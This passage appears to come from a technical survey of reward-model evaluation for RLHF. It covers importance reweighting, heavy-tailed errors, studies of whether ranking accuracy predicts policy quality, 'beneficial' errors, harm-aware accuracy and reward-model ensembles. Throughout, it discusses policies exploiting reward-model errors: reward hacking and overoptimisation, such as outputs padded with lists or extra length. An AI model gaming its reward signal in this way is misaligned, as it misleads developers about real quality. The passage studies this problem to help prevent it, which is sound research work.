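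The required sample grows quickly with response length because the divergence adds up over tokens. If the new policy has an average divergence of 0.05 per token, a 400-token response has a total divergence of 20, and the required sample is about $e^{20}$, or 485 million responses, for each prompt.

### When rare responses carry the weight

In the 37% of 100-response samples that do not include d, R1 and R3 agree on every response, so the estimated divergence and regret are zero for any $\beta$, even though the true regret at $\beta = 0.25$ is 2.19.

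The effective sample size, a common check on the weights, can make this worse. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, and a low value means that a few responses dominate the estimate. For R3 at $\beta = 0.25$, a typical sample of 100 without d has an effective size of about 20, which looks acceptable. If the sample includes d once, as it would on average, the effective size falls to about 2, even though the estimate is now right.

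Sampling from a different policy can help. Almost three in four responses from R3's policy at $\beta = 0.25$ are d, so a handful would reveal the problem. R1's policy produces d only about once in three million responses, so it would be much less useful to sample from than the reference. But sampling from R3's policy normally requires training it first, which reweighting was meant to avoid.

Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to find responses that the current policy might give and that a reward model scores badly. They aim to make such responses less likely, but one could use a similar sampler to look for responses on which two reward models disagree. That sampler would also need training, and it could still miss some of the disagreements.

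### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply when scores are heavy-tailed, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and so can't serve as a normaliser. No optimal policy exists in this case, since some other policy always does better on the penalised objective. Kwa and colleagues find that policies can then have enormous scores with almost no divergence from the reference.

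A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its $Z$ is finite, but estimating it may still be impossible in practice. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. The highest score is then typically around 100 in a sample of 10,000 responses and around 1,000 in a sample of a million. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate of $Z$ depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring response and grows enormously with the sample size.

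Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimiser that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold, which is roughly what best-of-n does when n is large. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to its starting level, because the accepted responses get their high scores from error. Using only rankings therefore doesn't prevent this loss.

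Clipping the scores to a fixed range makes the tail light, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which a few very large gains and losses matter a great deal. If the designer clips them, the agent has no reason to take them into account.

Light tails alone don't make a reward model safe either. R3 has only one error, and it is bounded, but it falls on the worst response. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between errors and true quality explains why optimising real reward models often lowers the true reward, even though the ones they tested appeared light-tailed.

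### Comparisons of real reward models

*PoEM* applies the closed form to trained language models. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its optimal policy is the reference policy times the old policies' probability ratios, each raised to the power of its weight. For example, the average of R1 and R3 scores d at 2. Combining their policies at $\beta = 1$ gives d a probability of 1.0%, the same as training on the average score would.

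The researchers fit the weights by regressing the new reward's scores on the log-ratios of existing policies. In one test, they used five policies trained on smaller reward models to predict the policy that training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family would produce. The prediction matched the trained policy's reward gain and was closer to that policy than the policy from a second training run was. When the five policies were replaced with policies trained on other groups' reward models, the prediction recovered less of the gain.

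They also found that policies can differ less than the rewards behind them. Across 20 policies trained on simple text measures such as formality and sentence length, the log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. For each of ten public reward models, the other policies explained more of its policy's log-ratio than the other reward models explained of its scores. They suggest this may be because the reference model has only a few directions that are easy to amplify. If so, some disagreements between reward models may have little effect on the trained policy.

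These language experiments used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers haven't tested whether the method predicts rare failures. The regression can fit its sample very well and still miss a response like d.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead compares the distributions of two reward models' scores during training. It argues that average scores miss differences among high-scoring responses, which influence the policy more. But the distributions don't show which response got which score. R1 gives the four responses scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and R3 gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. If all four responses were equally likely, the two distributions would be identical after standardising, although R1 ranks d last and R3 ranks it first. Standardising also removes differences in scale, which affect the policy unless the training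 algorithm removes them too.

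## Does a reward model's accuracy predict the policy that training produces?

Developers usually compare reward models by their ranking accuracy on a benchmark. The theorems and examples above show that an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers have trained policies on many reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies.

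### Flipped labels and human votes

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each one in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy optimised on the copy achieved:

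$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\hat\pi$ is the policy optimised on the copy, $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised on the ground truth, and $J$ is the expected score under the ground truth. In the example with four responses, optimising R3 with $\beta = 1$ achieves 76% of the improvement that optimising R1 does.

Wen and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between accuracy and improvement. It was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results.

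The correlation also depended on the test data. Accuracy at comparing excellent with middling responses best predicted PPO results, while accuracy at comparing middling with poor ones best predicted best-of-n results. This may be because PPO moves the policy further, and so needs correct scores among better responses. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

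Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solved this numerically, but there is a simple formula. If the accuracy is $A$, the share of any increase in score that reflects true reward is $\sin^2(180° \times (A - 0.5))$. That share is about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. Their reward models didn't all fit this pattern. With one choice of ground truth, the true score fell under nearly every copy as best-of-n selection became stronger, which noise of this kind can't cause.

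Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human preferences as the ground truth. They measured reward models with 12 metrics in 12 domains, then used the models to train policies with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. DPO learns from comparisons collected in advance, so these results may not carry over to PPO, which generates new responses throughout training.

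Average accuracy may also be the wrong way to summarize a reward model's performance. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a paper on what reward models and automatic evaluation metrics have in common, cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations predict the trained policy better than average performance does.

### Best-of-n and PPO in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Each prompt outside this last group has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%.

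For the best-of-n test, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven sets of tasks that included maths, coding and general knowledge. For each of 113 reward models, they calculated how well the language model would have done if it had returned the response that the reward model scored highest. These results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

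They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. A version of that model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models led to worse policies. But among reward models that suited the training setup, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

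Results fell sharply when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. They fell even more sharply when the reward model was built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tulu, even though both descend from the same base model. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, though some were among the highest scorers on the benchmark. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

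Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that later got worse didn't count against its reward model. This may partly explain why so many reward models looked equally good.

### Why an accurate reward model can lead to slow training

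Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Exact policy gradient without a KL penalty then changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average score. A response gets a large push if it is common and scores well above average.

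Let R5 be a reward model that ranks the four responses exactly as R1 does but puts the three best very close together. Starting from the reference policy, the pushes are:

| Response | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| R1 score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| R5 score | 2.98 | 2.99 | 3 | 0 |
| Push on logit under R1 | −0.335 | 0.099 | 0.253 | −0.017 |
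| Push on logit under R5 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.008 | −0.030 |

R5 has a ranking accuracy of 100%, and it gives the same policy as R1 under exact optimisation and best-of-n. But under policy gradient, the push on c is 31 times smaller with R5 than with R1. It is also smaller than the push on a, because a is more common and scores almost as high. The probability of c falls slightly at first.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in terms of reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn responses. In the example, it is 0.62 for R1 and 0.09 for R5, and nearly all of R5's variance comes from d. Dividing R5's scores by their standard deviation doesn't help much, because the gaps between a, b and c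 would still be only about 0.03.

They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound on training time is 10 times higher. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

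Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can raise it much faster if it gives one good response a far higher score than everything else. Razin and colleagues still see a use for accuracy, because inaccurate reward models are more likely to lower the true reward when training continues for long enough.

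In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with RLOO, a policy gradient method. A public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. They fitted five reward models to its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from the starting policy's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking. They then put all seven rewards, including ArmoRM, on the same scale. The table shows five of them.

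| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's own responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward model than under ArmoRM, and could start to fall.

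After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of responses) had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that accuracy is usually harmful.

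The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes gives the first response but rarely the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes gives the second response but rarely the first.

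Razin and colleagues tested this with several starting policies and four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model was best for every starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned. But it was too inaccurate for this increase to lead to a higher true reward.

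### Errors that a short run barely notices

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses a similar analysis to classify a reward model's individual mistakes as harmful, benign or beneficial, based on how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises.

Some mistakes are benign because the reward model scores the response below the policy's average. Training then generally lowers the response's probability, whether or not that score is correct, which does no harm unless it is the best response. Other mistakes are benign because the policy rarely produces the response, so it has little effect on the policy however high its score.

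R3, which gives the worst response the highest score, has an error of the second kind. Exact optimisation of R3 selects d, but policy gradient from the reference policy initially pushes c about 11 times as hard as d. In a numerical solution, the true score passes 2.9 within 20 units of time (one unit is 100 training steps at a learning rate of 0.01), and d has become rarer than at the start. It takes more than 3,000 units for d to dominate.

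The paper proves more generally that if two rewards differ only on a set of responses that is rare enough under the starting policy, the policies trained on them stay close for any chosen length of training. But the probability allowed for that set shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is weak for long runs. In a real language model, responses also share parameters, so increasing the probability of one can increase the probability of similar ones. A bad response that is rare at first could become common this way.

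### How mediocre responses stall training

A mistake can help if it lowers the score of a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise move toward. Suppose a starting policy gives b 69% of the time, d 30% and c 1%, and almost never gives a. Under R1, the true reward, the average score is 1.41, so b and c both score above average. But b is so much more common that its logit initially grows 26 times as fast as c's. The policy moves almost entirely to b, and the probability of c drops below 0.2% before it recovers. That probability takes more than 600 units of time to reach 90%.

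Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives b a score of 0. No common response scores above average any more, so the probability of c rises from the start and reaches 90% after about 26 units. The policy reaches the best response more than 20 times faster with the wrong reward than with the true one.

The main theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* applies when there is a best response, a mediocre response that scores above the starting average, and any number of bad responses that score below that average. If the best response is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward takes longer than training on a reward that gives the mediocre response the lowest score, and the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large.

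In the proof, if $p$ is the initial probability of the best response, training takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ under the true reward and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ under the wrong reward. The ratio between these bounds grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, which is less than 3 when $p$ is one in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees a large difference in training time but not a large ratio.

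The same mechanism also makes it harmful for a reward model to give a common bad response a middling score, because the policy can get stuck on that response even though the best one still scores highest. Whether it does depends partly on how similar the two responses are. The policy need not get stuck if training on the bad response also makes the best one more likely, but if training makes the best one less likely, the policy stays stuck longer and may never reach it.

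The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was initially much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the starting policy almost never meets both constraints, an all-or-nothing reward gives it very little to learn from.

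### Harm-aware accuracy

If some ranking mistakes do no harm, a measure that ignores them might predict training results better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes harm-aware ranking accuracy. Each of the $N$ test examples has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses $y_k^-$. The measure is

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{examples}} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_k \hat r(x,y_k^-) < \max\bigl\{\hat r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

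where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of a sample of the starting policy's own responses, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary accuracy requires the preferred response to score higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts an example as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since none of them is then likely to gain probability.

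For example, suppose a reward model matches R1 except that it swaps the scores of a and d. It wrongly ranks d above a, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't count this mistake because d's score of 1 is below the model's average score under the reference policy, 1.18. R3's mistake still counts because R3 gives d a score of 4, which is above its average of 1.71.

Harm-aware accuracy can also count serious mistakes as correct. If a reward model scores the best response too low, the policy won't learn to produce it, but the example still counts as correct whenever the rejected responses score below average. A reward model that scored the policy's own responses above every rejected response in the test set would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, however badly it scored the preferred responses.

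To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They ran each combination three times and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted the increase in true reward, and how much of the best available increase a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

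Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than ordinary accuracy on both tests. But its Spearman correlation with the increase in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model, and some of the correlations in the study were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to differ clearly from zero, so the results for any one language model are compatible with no relationship.

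Giving less weight to responses that the starting policy rarely produces didn't consistently improve the predictions, so rare responses in the test data are probably not the main reason that accuracy predicts so poorly. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the prompts used for training made the predictions markedly worse.

These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. One likely reason is that their reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong. The 13 public reward models differed in many other ways, including some that affect training without changing accuracy.

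### When the ground truth isn't another reward model

In most of these experiments, the ground truth is itself a reward model. If the reward models being tested share its mistakes, they get credit for them, and so do the policies trained on them. Both accuracy and improvement may then look better than people would judge them to be. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* repeated its test with a different ground truth and with an OpenAI model as the judge, and found similar trends, but those are learned judges too.

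*PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains language model agents to handle private information appropriately. Untrained language models predicted which of two responses people preferred with only 43% to 52% accuracy, and using one as the reward made the policy worse than it was at the start. Training the reward models raised their accuracy by 29 to 34 percentage points. Giving an untrained model the human annotations for each prompt produced the strongest reward in the study.

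*CleanRM* (2026) compares ways of correcting noisy preference labels before training a reward model. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the safety score on a test of harmful requests was 0.665 when the reward model learned from uncorrected labels. With two existing corrections, the score was 0.705 and 0.727. CleanRM's method did best on all three safety tests. As in Wen and colleagues' study, the reward models shared a task and data source, and differed mainly in the effect of wrong labels.

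The results in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* are mixed. For judges that give only a verdict, training the judge raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961. But among the training checkpoints of one reasoning judge, the most accurate did not produce the best policy.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checks a judge against an answer key during policy training. Across 25,600 responses per run, the judge's stated probability of a correct answer typically differed from the actual rate by 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

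However, the better reward only partly led to a better policy, because both judges gave the policy almost no usable signal in some groups of responses. Razin and colleagues' analysis predicts this if all the responses in a group get nearly the same score. Wen and colleagues also found that calibration error on a fixed dataset predicted the final policy poorly, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

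### The optimal policy and the policy reached

EPIC and STARC ignore changes to a reward function that leave the ranking of policies the same. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* objects that this ranking doesn't determine how training goes, because a change that preserves the ranking can slow learning down and one that alters it can speed learning up.

The mistake that scored b at 0 supports the first half of this objection. The reward model with this mistake has a STARC distance of 0.73 from R1, larger than R4's 0.48, but training with it was far faster than training with R1. No distance from the true reward can reflect this, because the true reward is always at distance zero from itself, even when it is slow to learn from.

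The second half is weaker for language models. When a policy answers one prompt at a time, only shifts and positive rescaling preserve the whole ranking of policies. Shifts don't affect the exact gradient. Multiplying R1 by 0.1 makes training without a KL penalty take ten times as long, but normalising the rewards, as many training algorithms do, removes this effect. R5 isn't a counterexample, because, like R4, it preserves only the ranking of individual responses. In tasks with many steps, potential shaping also preserves the ranking of policies, and it can greatly affect the speed of learning.

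STARC's regret bound still holds when training stops early, because it applies to any two policies. If a short run has raised the expected score under the wrong reward, the bound limits how far the true score can have fallen. But a developer can't use the bound to predict how much the true score will rise in a given number of steps.

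## What does disagreement within an ensemble tell us?

Ranking accuracy requires labelled comparisons, and regret requires a ground truth. A developer with neither can still train several reward models for the same task and see where their scores differ. Researchers call such a set an ensemble and treat disagreement between its members as a sign of uncertainty. They hope the scores will match where the training data determines the right score and differ where it doesn't.

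### Building an ensemble

Ensemble members trained in exactly the same way would be identical, so something has to vary. Training several small output layers, called heads, on top of one shared language model takes the least compute. It takes more to fine-tune several complete copies of the same pretrained model with different random seeds, which change the head's starting values and the order of the data. Repeating the pretraining as well takes the most.

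*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, lists other sources of variation. Each member can train on a different resample of the preference comparisons or have its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. Dropout needs only one network and switches off random parts of it, so the same response can get a different score each time. *RewardUQ* found that model size and starting point mattered most, and that much earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which LoRA ensembles worked better against reward hacking than linear heads did.

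Disagreement within an ensemble only measures uncertainty that shows up as differences between training runs. If annotators split evenly between two responses, every member can learn to score the responses equally, in which case the members agree even though the annotators don't.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as requiring too much computation for training in which the policy keeps producing new responses to score. Its method trains one reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward, then uses the median as the score and the width of an interval as the uncertainty. The method has a guarantee about how often the interval contains the reward. Such guarantees usually assume that new responses resemble the calibration data, which may stop being true as optimisation changes the responses.

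### Three ways to combine the scores

The optimiser needs one number for each response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to get it from $k$ members:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_\lambda = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

These are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. In the running example, R1 is the ground truth, R2 adds 10 to every score, and R3 gives the worst response, d, the highest score. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two-member ensembles give these combined scores:

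| Members | Rule | a | b | c | d | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R3 | Mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | c |
| R1 and R3 | Minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | c |
| R1 and R3 | Mean minus variance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | c |
| R2 and R3 | Mean | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | c |
| R2 and R3 | Minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | d |
| R2 and R3 | Mean minus variance | −6.5 | −5.5 | −4.5 | 2.5 | d |

All three rules correct R3's mistake when the other member is R1. The mean gives the least protection, because a large enough error can outweigh the correct scores. If R3 scored d above 6, the mean of R1 and R3 would rank d first, while the other two rules would still rank c first.

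*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution over scores, so that a single principle determines which score to optimise. One candidate is to prepare for a distribution worse than the predicted one, with a KL penalty on how much worse it can be. For $k$ equally likely scores, the standard formula for this is

$$-\tau \log\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} e^{-r_i/\tau}\Bigr)$$

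where $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. The result approaches the mean as $\tau$ grows and the minimum as $\tau$ approaches zero. For normally distributed scores, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. The three rules are therefore closely related, and differ mainly in how much caution they apply.

### Scores that differ by a constant

The two cautious rules fail for R2 and R3 in the table, even though R2 induces the same policy as the ground truth. The minimum never depends on R2, because R2's scores are always higher than R3's. The variance penalty fails because the two models' scores differ by 10 on a, b and c but only by 6 on d, where R3's error cancels part of the offset. The penalty is smallest on d, the one response that R3 gets wrong, so d ranks first for any $\lambda$ above 0.0625.

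Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that Bradley-Terry training allows each member to settle on a different constant for each prompt, which makes the minimum and the median meaningless. To prevent this, they add a small penalty to the training objective for each comparison:

$$\eta\,\bigl(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\bigr)^2$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, this pulls the two scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero without fixing the gap between them. We can also centre the scores afterwards by subtracting each member's average for that prompt under the reference policy. If we centre R2 and R3, all three rules choose c.

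Centring also changes which ensembles appear to disagree. The table shows the variance between two members, averaged over responses from the reference policy.

| Members | Average variance | After centring | Top response of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 25 | 0 | c and c |
| R1 and R3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | c and d |
| R1 and 2 × R1 | 0.85 | 0.16 | c and c |

R1 and R2 disagree on every response but induce the same policy. R1 and R3 agree on 99% of the reference policy's responses, but exact optimisation of one produces the best response and exact optimisation of the other produces the worst. Centring doesn't remove differences in scale, so R1 and 2 × R1 still look four times as far apart as R1 and R3.

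Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much of this variation occurs in practice. They trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored the responses in four parts of RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. They then calculated the variance, across the ten models, of the preferred response's score and of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, in which a constant offset cancels.

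| Part of RewardBench | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The comparison understates how much of the variance comes from offsets. If the models' errors on the two responses were independent, the gap between the scores would have twice the variance of a single score, because it contains two errors. If we assume the errors on both responses are equally large, we can calculate from the mean variances that Banerjee and colleagues also report that offsets account for about 72% of the variance on chat and 99% on reasoning.

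The models may still prefer the same responses despite the remaining variance. A variance of 1.38 is a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and variation of that size would often reverse a 1-point gap between two responses' scores but almost never a 5-point gap. Banerjee and colleagues found that the variance differed greatly between inputs, so the models disagree strongly on some pairs, which the average doesn't show.

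### Errors that every member shares

Combining scores cannot correct an error that all members make. Suppose an ensemble consists of R3 and a copy of R3 with 10 added. After centring, the variance is zero on every response, and all three rules choose d.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In the simplest version, each member's error on a response is a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u_j$, all of them independent. With $J$ members,

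$$\text{error variance of the mean} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Averaging the members of an ensemble reduces their individual errors but not the error they share, while disagreement depends only on the individual errors. If five members have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their mean has an error variance of 1.02 and their average disagreement is 0.08. If they instead have no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, their mean has an error variance of 0.2 and their average disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble is much more accurate, even though it has ten times as much disagreement.

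Adding members to an ensemble helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of members have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of the mean cannot fall below half that of a single member. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

They also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If we add some amount to the true quality of a response and subtract the same amount from every member's error, the scores stay the same. For the ensemble of R3 and its copy, d is the worst choice if R1 is the ground truth and the best if R3 is, but a developer would see the same scores in both cases.

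Finding errors that every member shares takes evidence from outside the ensemble. *RewardUQ* uses labelled comparisons to count the pairs that an ensemble confidently ranks wrongly, with uncertainty intervals for the two responses that don't overlap. A stronger reward model can also check the ensemble, but when it is wrong and the ensemble is right, every member appears to share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks avoid this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. This independence is most plausible when the checks work differently, as an exact answer checker and a learned judge do.

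Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors in trained policies. After training on a five-member ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Policies trained on each of three individual members reached a similar level. In a summarisation task, training on the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied. In another summarisation task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

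Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away. A policy can move to responses unlike any in that data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Similar accuracy, different choices

To study how the source of variation matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

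The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones, trained to score summaries of Reddit posts, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when each model scored the same 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the same summary the highest score only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models that shared a pretraining seed.

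Different choices are not necessarily bad, since several summaries may be about equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had the other models score each model's choices.

| Scored by | Average summary | Best of 64 | Share of the claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 | 100% |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 89% |
| Models with different pretraining seeds | 0.67 | 2.35 | 76% |

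About three quarters of the gain from best-of-64 selection also appeared in the scores of models with different pretraining, so selection mostly chose summaries that those models also scored highly. Models that shared a pretraining seed gave higher scores to summaries selected using each other's scores, which suggests that they shared some of the errors that led to those selections. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained policies by reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less as training went on, particularly under a weak KL penalty.

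Coste and colleagues also found that held-out performance didn't identify the reward model least prone to overoptimisation, in which the true score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Among five models trained with different seeds, the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

### Do ensembles lead to better policies?

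Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and in one version of the experiment they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on the same data with different seeds.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final true score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The choice among these three rules still made little difference to the final responses. With noisy labels, all three beat the single models' choices on about 58% of prompts.

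Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. The table compares single models with ensembles of five that average their members' scores. A larger reward model trained on the same human data scored the results.

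| Task and measure | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, win rate | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32, win rate | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Assistant, PPO with β = 0.05, score | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Assistant, PPO with β = 0.025, score | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The win rates are against the starting policy and use the largest reward models, while the PPO scores use the smallest. Varying the pretraining seed helped in every row, especially under strong optimisation. Halving the KL penalty lowered the score by about 1.5 points for both a single model and the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, but by only 0.5 for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. Evaluation with a separate language model that wasn't trained on the human data showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with the larger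 reward model, so the scores in the table may be too favourable.

The kind of error in the labels may explain the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the noise didn't favour any particular style. But human preferences can slightly favour a style, such as long answers, and every member of the ensemble can learn and exaggerate that bias.

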